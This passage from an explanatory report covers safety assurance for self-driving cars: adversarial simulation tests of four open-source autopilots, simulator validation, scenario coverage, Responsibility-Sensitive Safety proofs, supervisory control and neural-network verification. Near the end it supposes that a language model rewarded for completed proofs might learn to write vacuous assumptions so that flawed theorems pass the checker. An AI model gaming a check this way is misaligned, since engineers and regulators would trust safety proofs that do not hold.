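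Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreement with their simulation of ordinary traffic, which leaves open how well that simulation matches a real motorway. They say a full description of a scenario has six layers: road geometry, signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Their study deals mainly with road geometry and moving vehicles. They think the method could be extended to weather, given enough recorded data, but a Level 5 developer would need to cover all six layers.

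Later research has made the hostile traffic more flexible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test environment to the vehicle under test, because traffic trained to expose one car's weaknesses may be a poor test of another's. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) adds a control for how aggressively the other vehicles confront the car. A high setting helps find faults, but estimating a crash rate from them still requires the weights.

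### Four autopilots at the edge of a safe gap

Testers can also calculate where a car is most likely to go wrong. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) does this for four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The tests focus on the moment when a waiting car commits to going, for instance by pulling out at a junction. Each test involves the car, a vehicle approaching with right of way, and a vehicle ahead on the road the car is joining.

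For joining a main road, the approaching vehicle must be at least this far from the merging point:

critical gap = B(v) + v × T

where v is the speed limit, B(v) is the distance needed to brake from that speed, and T is the time the car takes to reach the merging point. The approaching driver can then still stop if the car gets in the way. A similar condition ensures that the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead.

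When Autoware approaches the merge at 10 metres per second, with just enough distance left to stop, it needs about 1.4 seconds to reach the merging point. In that time, a vehicle travelling at the limit of 80 km/h covers 31 metres, and it needs another 60 metres to brake, so the critical gap is about 92 metres. When the other vehicle was 85 metres away or less, Autoware waited. At 105 metres or more, it merged safely if there was room ahead. Between about 90 and 100 metres, it often began to merge, then slowed or stopped, and the other vehicle hit it. Tests at only 80 and 120 metres would have missed these crashes.

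The researchers placed their tests around such boundaries and varied the speeds and distances:

| Manoeuvre | Tests | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a main road | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lane | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27% |

"Failures" here include crashes, software breakdowns, getting stuck, stopping in the middle of a junction, and entering a junction while another vehicle was in it. The 27% failure rate does not show how often these autopilots would fail in traffic, because the tests were concentrated on hard cases and one fault could cause failures in dozens of similar tests. Comparisons between the autopilots also need care. When joining a main road, LGSVL crashed in 32% of its tests and Apollo in 0.8%. Autoware had no failures in its 381 lane-change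 tests, but it never changed lane in any of them.

Li and colleagues found that autopilots could crash even when the gap in traffic was much larger than the smallest safe one. They had hoped to reduce testing by assuming that a car that can merge into the smallest safe gap can manage any larger gap. Starting from rest, Autoware should have been able to merge when the other vehicle was 60 metres away, but it crashed when the vehicle began 205 metres away, because it waited and then pulled out just as the vehicle arrived. With software like this, passing the hardest test does not guarantee passing easier ones, so the tester has to sample the whole range.

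The researchers accept that a commercial system may be much better than free software, but they expect other autopilots to have a similar weakness. They also argue that simulated mileage totals, such as the 10 billion miles Waymo had driven by 2019, are unconvincing unless the developer explains which real situations the miles cover. Autoware's crashes in a band of about 10 metres support this argument. The researchers propose designing decision-making software by conventional methods, so that it behaves predictably, and using learned components only for perception.

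### Checking the simulator

A simulator can misrepresent how the car moves, what its sensors detect or how other people behave. The basic check is to run the same concrete scenario on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the car brakes, the path it takes and how close it comes to the other vehicle. If the simulated car stops 0.4 metres short of a dummy, but earlier comparisons showed that the simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by 0.6 metres, the tester should not count that run as a pass.

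Comparing a simulator with track tests cannot show that it is right about very rare failures. If the two agree in 60 tests out of 60, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that they disagree in fewer than about 5% of such cases. The simulator may be used to estimate a crash chance of one in a million. The developer therefore also needs physical reasons for trusting the model, such as tyre measurements on wet and icy surfaces, and separate comparisons in every condition for which the simulator will supply evidence, because agreement on dry tarmac does not support a result on snow.

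Many simulators skip the sensors and give the software under test the position and speed of everything nearby. Li and colleagues tested their autopilots this way, so all the failures they found occurred with perfect information about the surrounding traffic. Such tests work for checking decision-making, but they can't show that a camera would have missed the other vehicle.

To test the cameras and laser sensors, the simulator has to generate what they would receive. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company rFpro traces simulated rays of light to reproduce reflections, shadows, motion blur and the distortion from cameras that record an image line by line. This takes too much computation to run in real time, so a more realistic picture can mean fewer tests. The picture may still contain errors that affect the software's detections but make no difference to a human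 viewer. Testers can check for such errors by comparing what the software detects in real recordings and in simulated copies of the same scenes.

The newest simulators generate sensor data with a "world model", a neural network trained on recorded driving to predict what the sensors would register next if the car steered or braked in a given way. The British company Wayve described its GAIA-2 model in 2025. Waymo announced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 in February 2026. Waymo's model generates both camera and laser data and can create scenes that the company's cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

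A world model makes it much easier to test how a car reacts to something strange, and it can reproduce details that a programmer would not have thought to include. It has two drawbacks as evidence for a failure rate. The network was trained on few examples of rare events, so its predictions are least reliable where the tester needs them most. Nobody knows how often a car would meet an elephant on real roads either, so the tester cannot calculate the weight P/q, and the crash rate remains as uncertain as before even if the car stops for the generated elephant.

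Simulating people is a different problem, because they react to what the car does. The simplest approach is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers do not react, so if the car brakes earlier than the one in the original recording, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it. Testers therefore use models of drivers who respond to the car. The University of Michigan, where the 2023 study was done, uses data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record how cars and pedestrians move, according to the university transport centre CCAT. If the simulated drivers are a little more courteous than real ones, the simulated crash rate will be too low. Testers can check for this by comparing how often close calls occur in the simulation and in fresh recordings. The check is less useful for drivers who are drunk, asleep or fleeing the police, because they will be scarce in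 both.

The United Nations rules of June 2026 make these checks a legal requirement. UN News reports that manufacturers have to show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the requirement extends to track and road tests. This is sensible, since a track test with a foam dummy on a dry surface is also a model of real driving.

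rFpro, which sells simulators and so benefits from the change, summarised the draft in rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers must state what each set of simulation tools is suitable for, along with its limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also document estimates of numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle rules, records a late proposal to write the duty to document scope and limits into the text. The simulation software company Siemens notes that the assessment framework also looks at how the manufacturer manages its models, which matters because an unrecorded change to a tyre model could invalidate a year of results.

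Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. A European Commission proposal from April would let them choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (ODD). They could use simulation only for what the tools can represent. For a Level 5 car, the edge is white-out snow or deep floodwater, which are among the hardest conditions to simulate.

### Coverage when the list has no end

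When a developer reports that tests have covered 98% of scenarios, the figure is the number of scenarios tested divided by the number on the developer's list. Nobody knows how long a full list for the open road would be, so the figure shows only how much of the existing list has been tested. It rises when the developer tests more of the listed scenarios, but also when the developer leaves untested ones off the list.

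The loosest standard of coverage is to run each functional scenario at least once, and a stricter one is to sample the full range of every quantity. Testers can also include every pair of values. For the ten road features considered earlier, each with five values, fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can contain every pair, while testing every combination would take almost ten million. The smaller set would include darkness with rain, and rain with a person pushing a bicycle, but it might never combine all three.

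Li and colleagues suggest that, if such a measure is sound, two sets of tests with the same coverage should give roughly the same result. A developer can check this by dividing a large collection of tests into two sets that score equally. If one set reveals 5 faults and the other 50, the measure leaves out something that affects the car's performance. Given Autoware's behaviour at the merge, a measure that counted only whether the tests had included "short" and "long" gaps would fail this check.

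Regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An auditor could judge this for a Level 4 taxi in Phoenix by learning what driving conditions are like in that city. For a Level 5 car, foreseeable conditions include most of what happens on any road in the region. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed recommended at the 2024 seminar that developers widen the conditions gradually, as Waymo does. He also listed ODD coverage as an unsolved research problem, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. A company that approaches Level 5 gradually must still eventually defend a claim about all conditions.

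Developers can better test such a claim by taking fresh recordings from places not used to build the catalogue and counting the events that match no tested scenario. If a million miles contain 200 such events, the catalogue misses one every 5,000 miles on average, and the developer can examine how dangerous those 200 were. The count includes only events that the matching software flags as unmatched. Situations too rare to appear in the recordings need the statistical estimate described earlier.

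The claim also needs the frequencies (f in the sum above) for each region, season and type of road where customers will drive. Moose are a routine hazard in northern Sweden and absent from Spain, so a single European average would be too low for northern Sweden and too high for Spain.

Measuring how often a rare scenario occurs requires recording many miles of driving. As with deaths, a 20% margin of error requires about 96 events. If the event happens once every 10 million miles, that is 960 million miles. Ordinary cars with cameras can record these miles. A million of them, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover the distance in a month. Scenario frequencies are therefore much easier to measure than the crash rates of self-driving cars, though people may drive differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

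The developer must also measure how often conditions occur together, because multiplying their separate frequencies can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 1% of miles are in dense fog and a car meets the tail of a stationary queue once every 1,000 miles. If the two were unrelated, a car would meet a queue in fog once every 100,000 miles. But fog causes crashes, which cause queues. If queues are ten times as common in fog as on average, a car meets one in fog once every 10,000 miles, and its risk from that scenario is ten times what the developer calculated.

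The frequencies in a scenario catalogue also go out of date. Shared electric scooters were almost unknown on city streets in 2016 but common by 2019, so their frequency in a catalogue built from 2016 recordings would have been close to zero.

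## Proving driving decisions correct by mathematics

A mathematical proof about merging would cover every gap between vehicles, including the narrow range in which Autoware crashed. Engineers are far from proving a whole car correct, but they can prove properties of its decisions, such as when to brake or pull out. To do so, they must first write down how the car moves and what other road users might do.

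The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted a guarantee that developers would not have to re-establish by driving billions of miles after every software change. They expressed five rules of good driving mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

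### The safe following distance

Under RSS, an automated car following another car in a single lane has to keep a gap large enough to stop without touching it, even in the worst case. In that case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the automated car accelerates during the time it takes to react.

Let v be the speed of the automated car, ρ its reaction time and a the most it might accelerate during that time. While reacting, it travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. If b is the braking it can be sure of achieving, it needs another (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop. The front car, travelling at speed w and braking at no more than B, stops after w² / 2B. The safe distance is what the automated car covers minus what the front car covers:

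d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the rule sets it to zero.

Take both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, own braking of 4 and front braking of 8. The automated car covers 10.25 metres while reacting, reaches 21 metres per second and needs 55.1 metres to brake. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

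10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend. On a slippery road that halves both cars' braking, it becomes

10.25 + 110.25 − 50 = 70.5 metres

The theorem holds in both cases, but it guarantees safety only if the car correctly identifies which case applies. If the car assumes a dry road and keeps a gap of 40.4 metres, but can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h). A car that cannot estimate its grip could assume the worst, that it will brake weakly and the car in front will brake strongly. Its safe distance would then be 95.5 metres, and a lane full of such cars would carry less than half as much traffic as one with gaps of 40.4 metres.

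Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses another condition that is easy to overlook. The proof works only if b is smaller than B, so that the car in front can brake harder than the one behind. If an automated car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared follows a lorry that can manage only 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The car actually needs about 1.9 metres, because it gains on the lorry while it is reacting and for a moment afterwards. A developer who improved the car's brakes and updated b without rereading the proof would have a formula that allowed a collision.

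Hasuo also points out that the original proofs, written by hand, could contain mistakes, especially for complicated scenarios. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses this for the rule on following another car. It proves that no collisions occur using KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof about moving systems. It then turns the checked model into Python code, in a way that preserves the proof, to compare the model with a simulator.

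### Why a car that follows the rules causes no crash

The safe distance covers one emergency. To cover a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction, which means showing that the journey starts safely and that each safe situation can lead only to another safe one.

The journey starts safely because a parked car has not hit anyone and the rules forbid it to set off while the gap ahead is unsafe. While the gap stays above the safe distance, there is no collision. If the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to brake at b or harder after its reaction time at the latest. The safe distance is exactly the distance this response requires, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. If it has stopped, it must wait until the gap is safe again. The same argument then applies from this new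 safe situation, so it covers a journey of any length.

A similar distance applies sideways, and two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions. With many cars around, the automated car works out the limit that each one places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules never require opposite actions. RSS does not require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, and the proof would fail. The paper concludes that if everyone on the road followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

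Not everyone will follow the rules, so the claim for a single automated car is weaker. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* states it as a promise that the car "will never cause an accident". In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. The promise therefore does not cover many crashes in which the car could still hurt somebody. For example, the car is not responsible if a pedestrian walks out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, or if the driver in front brakes harder than B.

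In some crashes, nobody involved is clearly responsible. Suppose the automated car is following another on a motorway at 30 metres per second, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even braking at 10 metres per second squared, the automated car would need 45 metres to stop. The paper does not require it to keep that far back in case every car ahead is hiding an obstacle, because few people could drive that way in motorway traffic. The automated car is allowed to assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is false, it could hit the stationary vehicle, and the driver who swerved would not be involved in the crash.

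Courts have to make distinctions like these, and Hasuo considers RSS useful for deciding who is liable. But most of the acceptance criteria discussed earlier count injuries and deaths, whoever caused them. Other drivers appear to have caused the fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, so proving that a car never causes a crash would not rule out deaths like these. The fifth rule helps a little, because it requires the car to take evasive action, if it safely can, when someone else has broken the rules.

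### Computing where everyone could go

RSS relies on formulas for a limited number of worst cases. Reachability analysis is more general and computes every position that other road users could reach over the next few seconds. The automated car may then choose only paths that avoid all those positions.

If another car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 8 metres per second squared, then after t seconds it must be somewhere in a circle centred 15t metres ahead of where it started, with a radius of ½ × 8 × t² metres. The radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. The automated car looks for a path that avoids the circle at every moment and ends with a stop in a safe place. It drives the first part of this path and then looks for a new one. If it cannot find one, it completes the old path, which it has already checked,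 so it always has a safe path to follow.

After three seconds the circle covers every lane of most roads, so a car that tried to avoid all of it could hardly move. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that Matthias Althoff and his colleagues therefore leave out any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for a crash. Their method then guarantees that the car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. Reachability analysis thus makes much the same assumption about other people as RSS does. It also requires a lot of computation, a drawback that *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020) notes even for the simple task of following another car.

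Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, proved that a method of predicting these occupied areas is correct. He used Isabelle, a general program for checking proofs, to cover both the geometry and the computer's rounding errors. He also applied reachability analysis to the automated car itself. He calculated all the positions and speeds the car might have after each manoeuvre in a library, then searched for sequences of manoeuvres that would satisfy a plan whichever of those positions and speeds the car had. The proofs assume that sensor readings stay within known bounds.

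### Traffic rules in logic

A car can avoid every collision and still drive illegally, so engineers have also tried to prove that it obeys traffic law. They first have to make the law precise. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front without saying how many metres that is. Rizaldi mentions an earlier proof about a car's controller, which assumed that 5 metres was safe. With the RSS values used above, a car at 72 km/h needs eight times that distance.

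Rizaldi wrote German rules for overtaking in temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Under these rules, a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone coming up from behind, and must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible. To define "overtaking", he had to represent lanes as shapes on a map and prove that a function for finding the car's lane is correct. The resulting monitor checks whether a planned or recorded path obeys the rules. A car could run the monitor on every plan and reject those that fail, even if a neural network produced them.

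The monitor can be only as accurate as the translation of the law into logic. Nobody can prove that a formula matches what the German parliament or a judge would understand by "as soon as possible". The developer of a Level 5 car would have to repeat the translation for every country where the car is sold, and some rules, such as California's "due care", would be much harder to translate than the rules on overtaking.

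### Supervisors

Supervisory control is a way to analyse software that moves between a limited number of states, such as "indicating left" or "changing lane". Engineers describe the system as a set of these states and the events that lead from one to another, and describe the required behaviour in the same form. A program then either builds a supervisor, which blocks every event that would lead to a forbidden state, or checks whether an existing design can reach such a state.

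Selvaraj (2022), in *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods*, used the second option on real lane-change software. The car was required to always move to the side it was indicating. Supremica, a supervisory control program, found a sequence of events that violated this requirement. TLC, which explores every state of a model by a different method, also found a violation. Reviews and simulation confirmed that the software contained a bug.

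This is a good use of mathematics because the error depended on an unusual order of events that a tester might never have tried. However, Selvaraj and his colleagues had to translate the program into models by hand, and they doubt that this would be practical for much larger programs. The number of states in a model also grows rapidly when engineers add details such as distances and speeds. An attempt to prove the program code correct directly was less informative, because when the tool could not prove a statement, it often did not show whether the code or the statement was wrong.

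A supervisor can also monitor a system that is too complicated to verify. Hasuo recommends letting an advanced controller, which may include neural networks, normally drive the car while a simple module checks whether the RSS conditions are about to fail. If they are, the module hands control to a basic controller that carries out the proper response. Only the module and the basic controller need a proof. Selvaraj and colleagues verified five versions of a similar safety controller without having to know how the main controller makes its decisions.

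Ideally, a supervisor intervenes only when it must. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) describes one for junctions that overrides drivers only if what they are about to do would lead to a collision. On a road with plenty of space, it would never override the driver or the neural network.

### Proving a faulty design safe

A proof checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from the model, but the model can be wrong in ways that make a dangerous car look safe. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact found two such errors and described them in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022).

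One of the errors comes from a reasonable assumption. No car can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of it, so the engineers assume that obstacles are always far enough away for the car to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared and sees an obstacle 50 metres ahead, which is just far enough. The controller is faulty and does not brake, so one second later a stationary obstacle would be 30 metres away, which is too close. But if the model sets the obstacle's position afresh at every step and discards any case that breaks the assumption, it discards this one. In every remaining case, the obstacle has moved at least 20 metres further away. The car therefore never reaches it, and the proof checker correctly confirms that the model contains no collision, even though the car never brakes.

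The other error is to assume so much that the controller has nothing to do. If the model assumes that the rest of the car only ever requests braking, any safety controller will pass, including one that does nothing. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and the model contains no behaviour, so every claim about its behaviour is vacuously true.

Selvaraj and colleagues proved that certain conditions on the loop invariant rule out both errors. The loop invariant is a statement that must be true before and after each cycle of the controller, and the proof by induction relies on it. In their examples, the conditions distinguished the faulty controller from a correct one. As a cruder check, a reviewer can replace the controller with one that never brakes and see whether the proof still succeeds. Neither check would reveal that the engineers had used the wrong braking figure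 for snow or left out cyclists.

People can also make mistakes when they turn a requirement into a theorem. Selvaraj points out that he and his colleagues assumed, but did not prove, that a car keeping to the critical speed at the critical position will avoid a collision.

### Whether separate proofs add up

Engineers prove the manoeuvres in a journey safe one at a time, but a sequence of safe manoeuvres can still be unsafe. For example, one proof might cover driving along a road, and another might cover stopping at a junction, provided that the car starts braking at least 50 metres away. On a bend with a high hedge, the car may not detect the junction until it is 30 metres away. It has followed the road safely up to that point, but the proof for the junction does not apply because its starting condition is not met. To join the proofs, the engineers have to show that each manoeuvre always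 ends in a state from which the next can safely begin. In this example, the car would have to slow down before the bend.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, show how to prove driving decisions correct for a simplified form of driving. They divide driving situations into three types: following a road, merging with traffic that has priority, and crossing a junction. For each type, they give a way of driving and prove it safe, using the distances the car can see ahead and to the side. They then prove that a car that drives safely in each type of situation is safe in any sequence of them, as long as the changes between situations meet some easily checked conditions. Their method covers overtaking, motorways, and junctions with lights or signs.

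This result is important because it reduces an endless list of journeys to three kinds of situation. Sifakis and others tested four autopilots and found that they sometimes crashed in large gaps after handling smaller ones. A car built this way would avoid that fault, because its design would make it safe in every gap that is large enough.

Bozga and Sifakis distinguish this problem from completeness, which is whether the chosen ways of driving are enough for all circumstances. Their theorem does not prove completeness. A driver sometimes has to reverse down a single-track lane to let a tractor pass, drive across a field to park at a festival, or cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Each manoeuvre would need its own analysis or an argument that it fits one of the three types. RSS has a version for places without lanes, such as car parks, but Hasuo says a comprehensive set of rules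 would take enormous effort, because even a simple scenario needs a nontrivial proof and there are so many scenarios.

He still thinks the effort is worthwhile, since a correct proof stays correct and others can use it for decades. In the meantime, a supervisor can enforce the rules that exist and leave the advanced controller to handle situations they don't cover. A Level 5 developer will need some other kind of evidence that the car is safe in those situations.

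### Reasonable behaviour and who defines it

All these proofs need assumptions about other road users. In 2022 the engineers' association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, which sets out the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour a safety model should make assumptions about, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. The standard does not set the values, so a developer can follow it and still choose values that are too optimistic.

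In the dry-road example, assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, instead of 8, cuts the safe distance from 40.4 metres to 32. The automated car then leaves less room for others to cut in, and its passengers have a smoother journey. But if the front car does brake at 8, and the automated car brakes only as hard as the rule requires, the automated car will hit it at about 8 metres per second. The automated car would not be responsible under RSS, because the driver in front broke the assumption, so a company that chooses its own values also chooses which crashes count as its fault.

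Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators should set the values, which could differ between dry, wet and icy roads. This would remove the conflict of interest, but regulators would still have to use judgement, because no value is both safe and practical in every case. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would be 65.4 metres, and other drivers would constantly move into the space. Each time, the automated car would have to brake to restore the gap, which could annoy or endanger the people behind it. Hasuo describes ways to make the rules less cautious, such as letting the car swerve as well as brake, but these make the proofs more complicated.

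*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS tries to allow assertive driving and forbid aggressive driving, but where the line falls depends on what a particular society accepts. A set of values for Pittsburgh, where drivers turning left often go first, could be wrong in a city where nobody gives way like that. The paper also argues that because RSS states its rules as equations of motion and not in logic, nobody can work out what the rules imply together. It proposes a logic of obligations and permissions to fill that gap.

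### People on foot

Pedestrians are the hardest case for assumptions about reasonable behaviour. One example in RSS is a person standing on a residential street. If she may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, she moves 50 centimetres, so the car has to be able to stop before it comes that close to her. An adult who has seen the car might well behave this way, but a four-year-old running after a ball would not slow down after half a second.

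People the car cannot see are a greater problem. If it had to assume that somebody might run out from behind any parked van, it would crawl down most city streets. RSS therefore lets it assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly step into its path. The case in the first section, where a boy ran out between two vans, would count as an "unreasonable situation", and the theorem would not cover it.

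A regulator could set a stricter assumption where children are likely. Suppose the car has to be able to stop for anyone who appears 15 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and would hit the child at about 29 km/h. From 30 km/h it needs only 8.5 metres. The mathematics shows exactly how much a lower speed shortens the stopping distance, but it cannot determine whether parents and drivers would accept 30 km/h on every street with parked vans. Even at that speed, the car could not stop in time for a child who appeared 3 metres ahead.

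RSS, Rizaldi, and Bozga and Sifakis also assume, in one form or another, that the car correctly perceives whatever is in view.

### The debate over "provably safe" cars

These objections came up together in a 2024 public argument over David Manheim's essay, now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. Manheim wanted to show that proofs can be useful in the messy physical world. He proposed starting with a small operating system that engineers have proved free of certain faults, adding sensors with known failure rates, and letting a neural network drive while a verified gate blocks any action RSS forbids.

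Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied that safety in an open world cannot be proved. The car would have to know how uncertain it was about things unlike any it had met, and he believes no method can guarantee this. He also mentioned toddlers, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter, whose movements are hard to predict. Manheim accepted the general point but said his claim was narrower, about cars that do not cause accidents. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim changed his title accordingly.

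Another critic objected to Manheim's claim that cars following RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. The critic pointed out that a road might be more slippery than the car believed, or a pedestrian might break the rules. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and argued that no driver, human or machine, can promise more. He is right that nobody can promise to avoid every crash, but the correction is significant because a buyer or regulator who hears "provably safe" will probably think of the original claim.

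The participants also disagreed about whether the gate could work. One doubted it, because a gate strict enough to be proved safe might stop the car from driving well, while a looser one might let dangerous actions through. Manheim answered that to enforce most of the rules, the gate would only need to limit the car's speed and check a simple distance before a lane change. That is plausible on a motorway but less so in a crowded market street, where a car has to edge forward among people who are constantly within its safe distance.

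Another commenter asked who causes a crash when a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city should have cleared. RSS does not settle this question, because it assigns responsibility only to road users who fail to make the proper response. A Level 5 developer cannot treat the ice as somebody else's fault, because the car has to drive on icy roads whether or not the city has salted them.

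Dietterich's objection rules out a proof that covers everything a Level 5 car might meet, but it is much weaker against proofs about particular decisions. A developer who has proved that the car always keeps a safe distance from the vehicles it detects has eliminated a whole class of errors, and can therefore start counting miles with higher prior confidence that the car is safe.

Manheim's supporters also hoped that AI would take over much of the work. One of them had been waiting for language models that could prove theorems, write verified software and translate ordinary requirements into logic. Models can now write machine-checked proofs of very difficult theorems, so the work of proving should become less of an obstacle. For example, Selvaraj reports that finding the right loop invariants for the safety controller took repeated attempts and expert knowledge. A model could propose thousands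 of candidates, and nobody would have to trust it, because KeYmaera X would reject any that did not work.

Assumptions and requirements have no such safeguard. If a model wrote the assumption that lets an obstacle retreat from a car that never brakes, the proof checker would accept the result, just as it does when a person makes that mistake. A model rewarded for completed proofs might learn to write such assumptions more often, since they make the theorem easier to prove. Developers who use AI for this work will therefore need more people who can read a specification and notice what is missing.

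## Assuring perception and other learned parts

The proofs about braking and merging start from a list of nearby objects, with their positions and speeds. On a real car, software must produce that list from camera images, radar echoes and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. Most of this software consists of neural networks trained on labelled examples. If the networks leave a pedestrian off the list, the car may drive towards her even though its controller has been proved correct.

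Engineers cannot simply extend the proof to cover the networks, because they have no complete specification to check the networks against. A developer can define "pedestrian" in words, but the network receives a camera image as a few million numbers, and a specification would have to state which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. Those combinations would have to include a pedestrian who is in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress, or visible only as a pair of feet below the door of a van.

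### What neural-network verifiers prove

Researchers can prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. If x is the original image, x′ an altered version and ε the largest change allowed to any colour value, the property is

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then label(x′) = label(x)

A common choice for ε is 1/255, which lets each colour value in an ordinary digital image change by at most one step on the 0-to-255 scale. A 52-by-52-pixel image has 8,112 colour values. Each can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, so there are about 3⁸¹¹² altered images, far too many to test one by one.

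Verifiers calculate with ranges instead. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2a − b and passes on the result if it is positive. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such ranges through every layer. If the lowest score for "pedestrian" is still above the highest score for any other label, the proof is complete. The ranges are often too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. For an x between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic gives x − x as anything from −1 to 1. To narrow the ranges, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

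The newest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, performed on the tests closest to driving. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training.

| Network | Size | Allowed change | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
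| VGG16, labelling photographs | 138 million parameters | Small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | Small changes to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | One step per colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 1 to 15 steps per value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
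| Indoor object labelling | 0.5–7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, yet the winning verifier failed to solve 77 of the 200 transformer cases. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave 10 incorrect or unsupported answers on other tests. The transformer test is bad at exposing false proofs because its designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Verifiers are software too, so a safety case that relies on one needs evidence that it works.

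No program produced a proof for the traffic signs, but the winner found 36 slight alterations that made a network misread the sign. Such disproofs are useful because they give the developer actual failures to study.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved usually makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, labelled 57% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could confirm robustness for only 35%. A driving company could not use a network like that. According to *LipSSD* (2026), verification methods for object detectors do not yet work on large detection models and datasets.

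This gap may narrow quickly. Two researchers had an AI coding tool write a new verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the main competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 problems with no wrong answers. The winner solved 3,164.

Even a verifier that could handle any network would not prove that a car detects every pedestrian. If a pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the pixel values along her outline may change by 100 steps, because a dark coat replaces bright pavement. In the indoor test, researchers tried to cover movement of the camera, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

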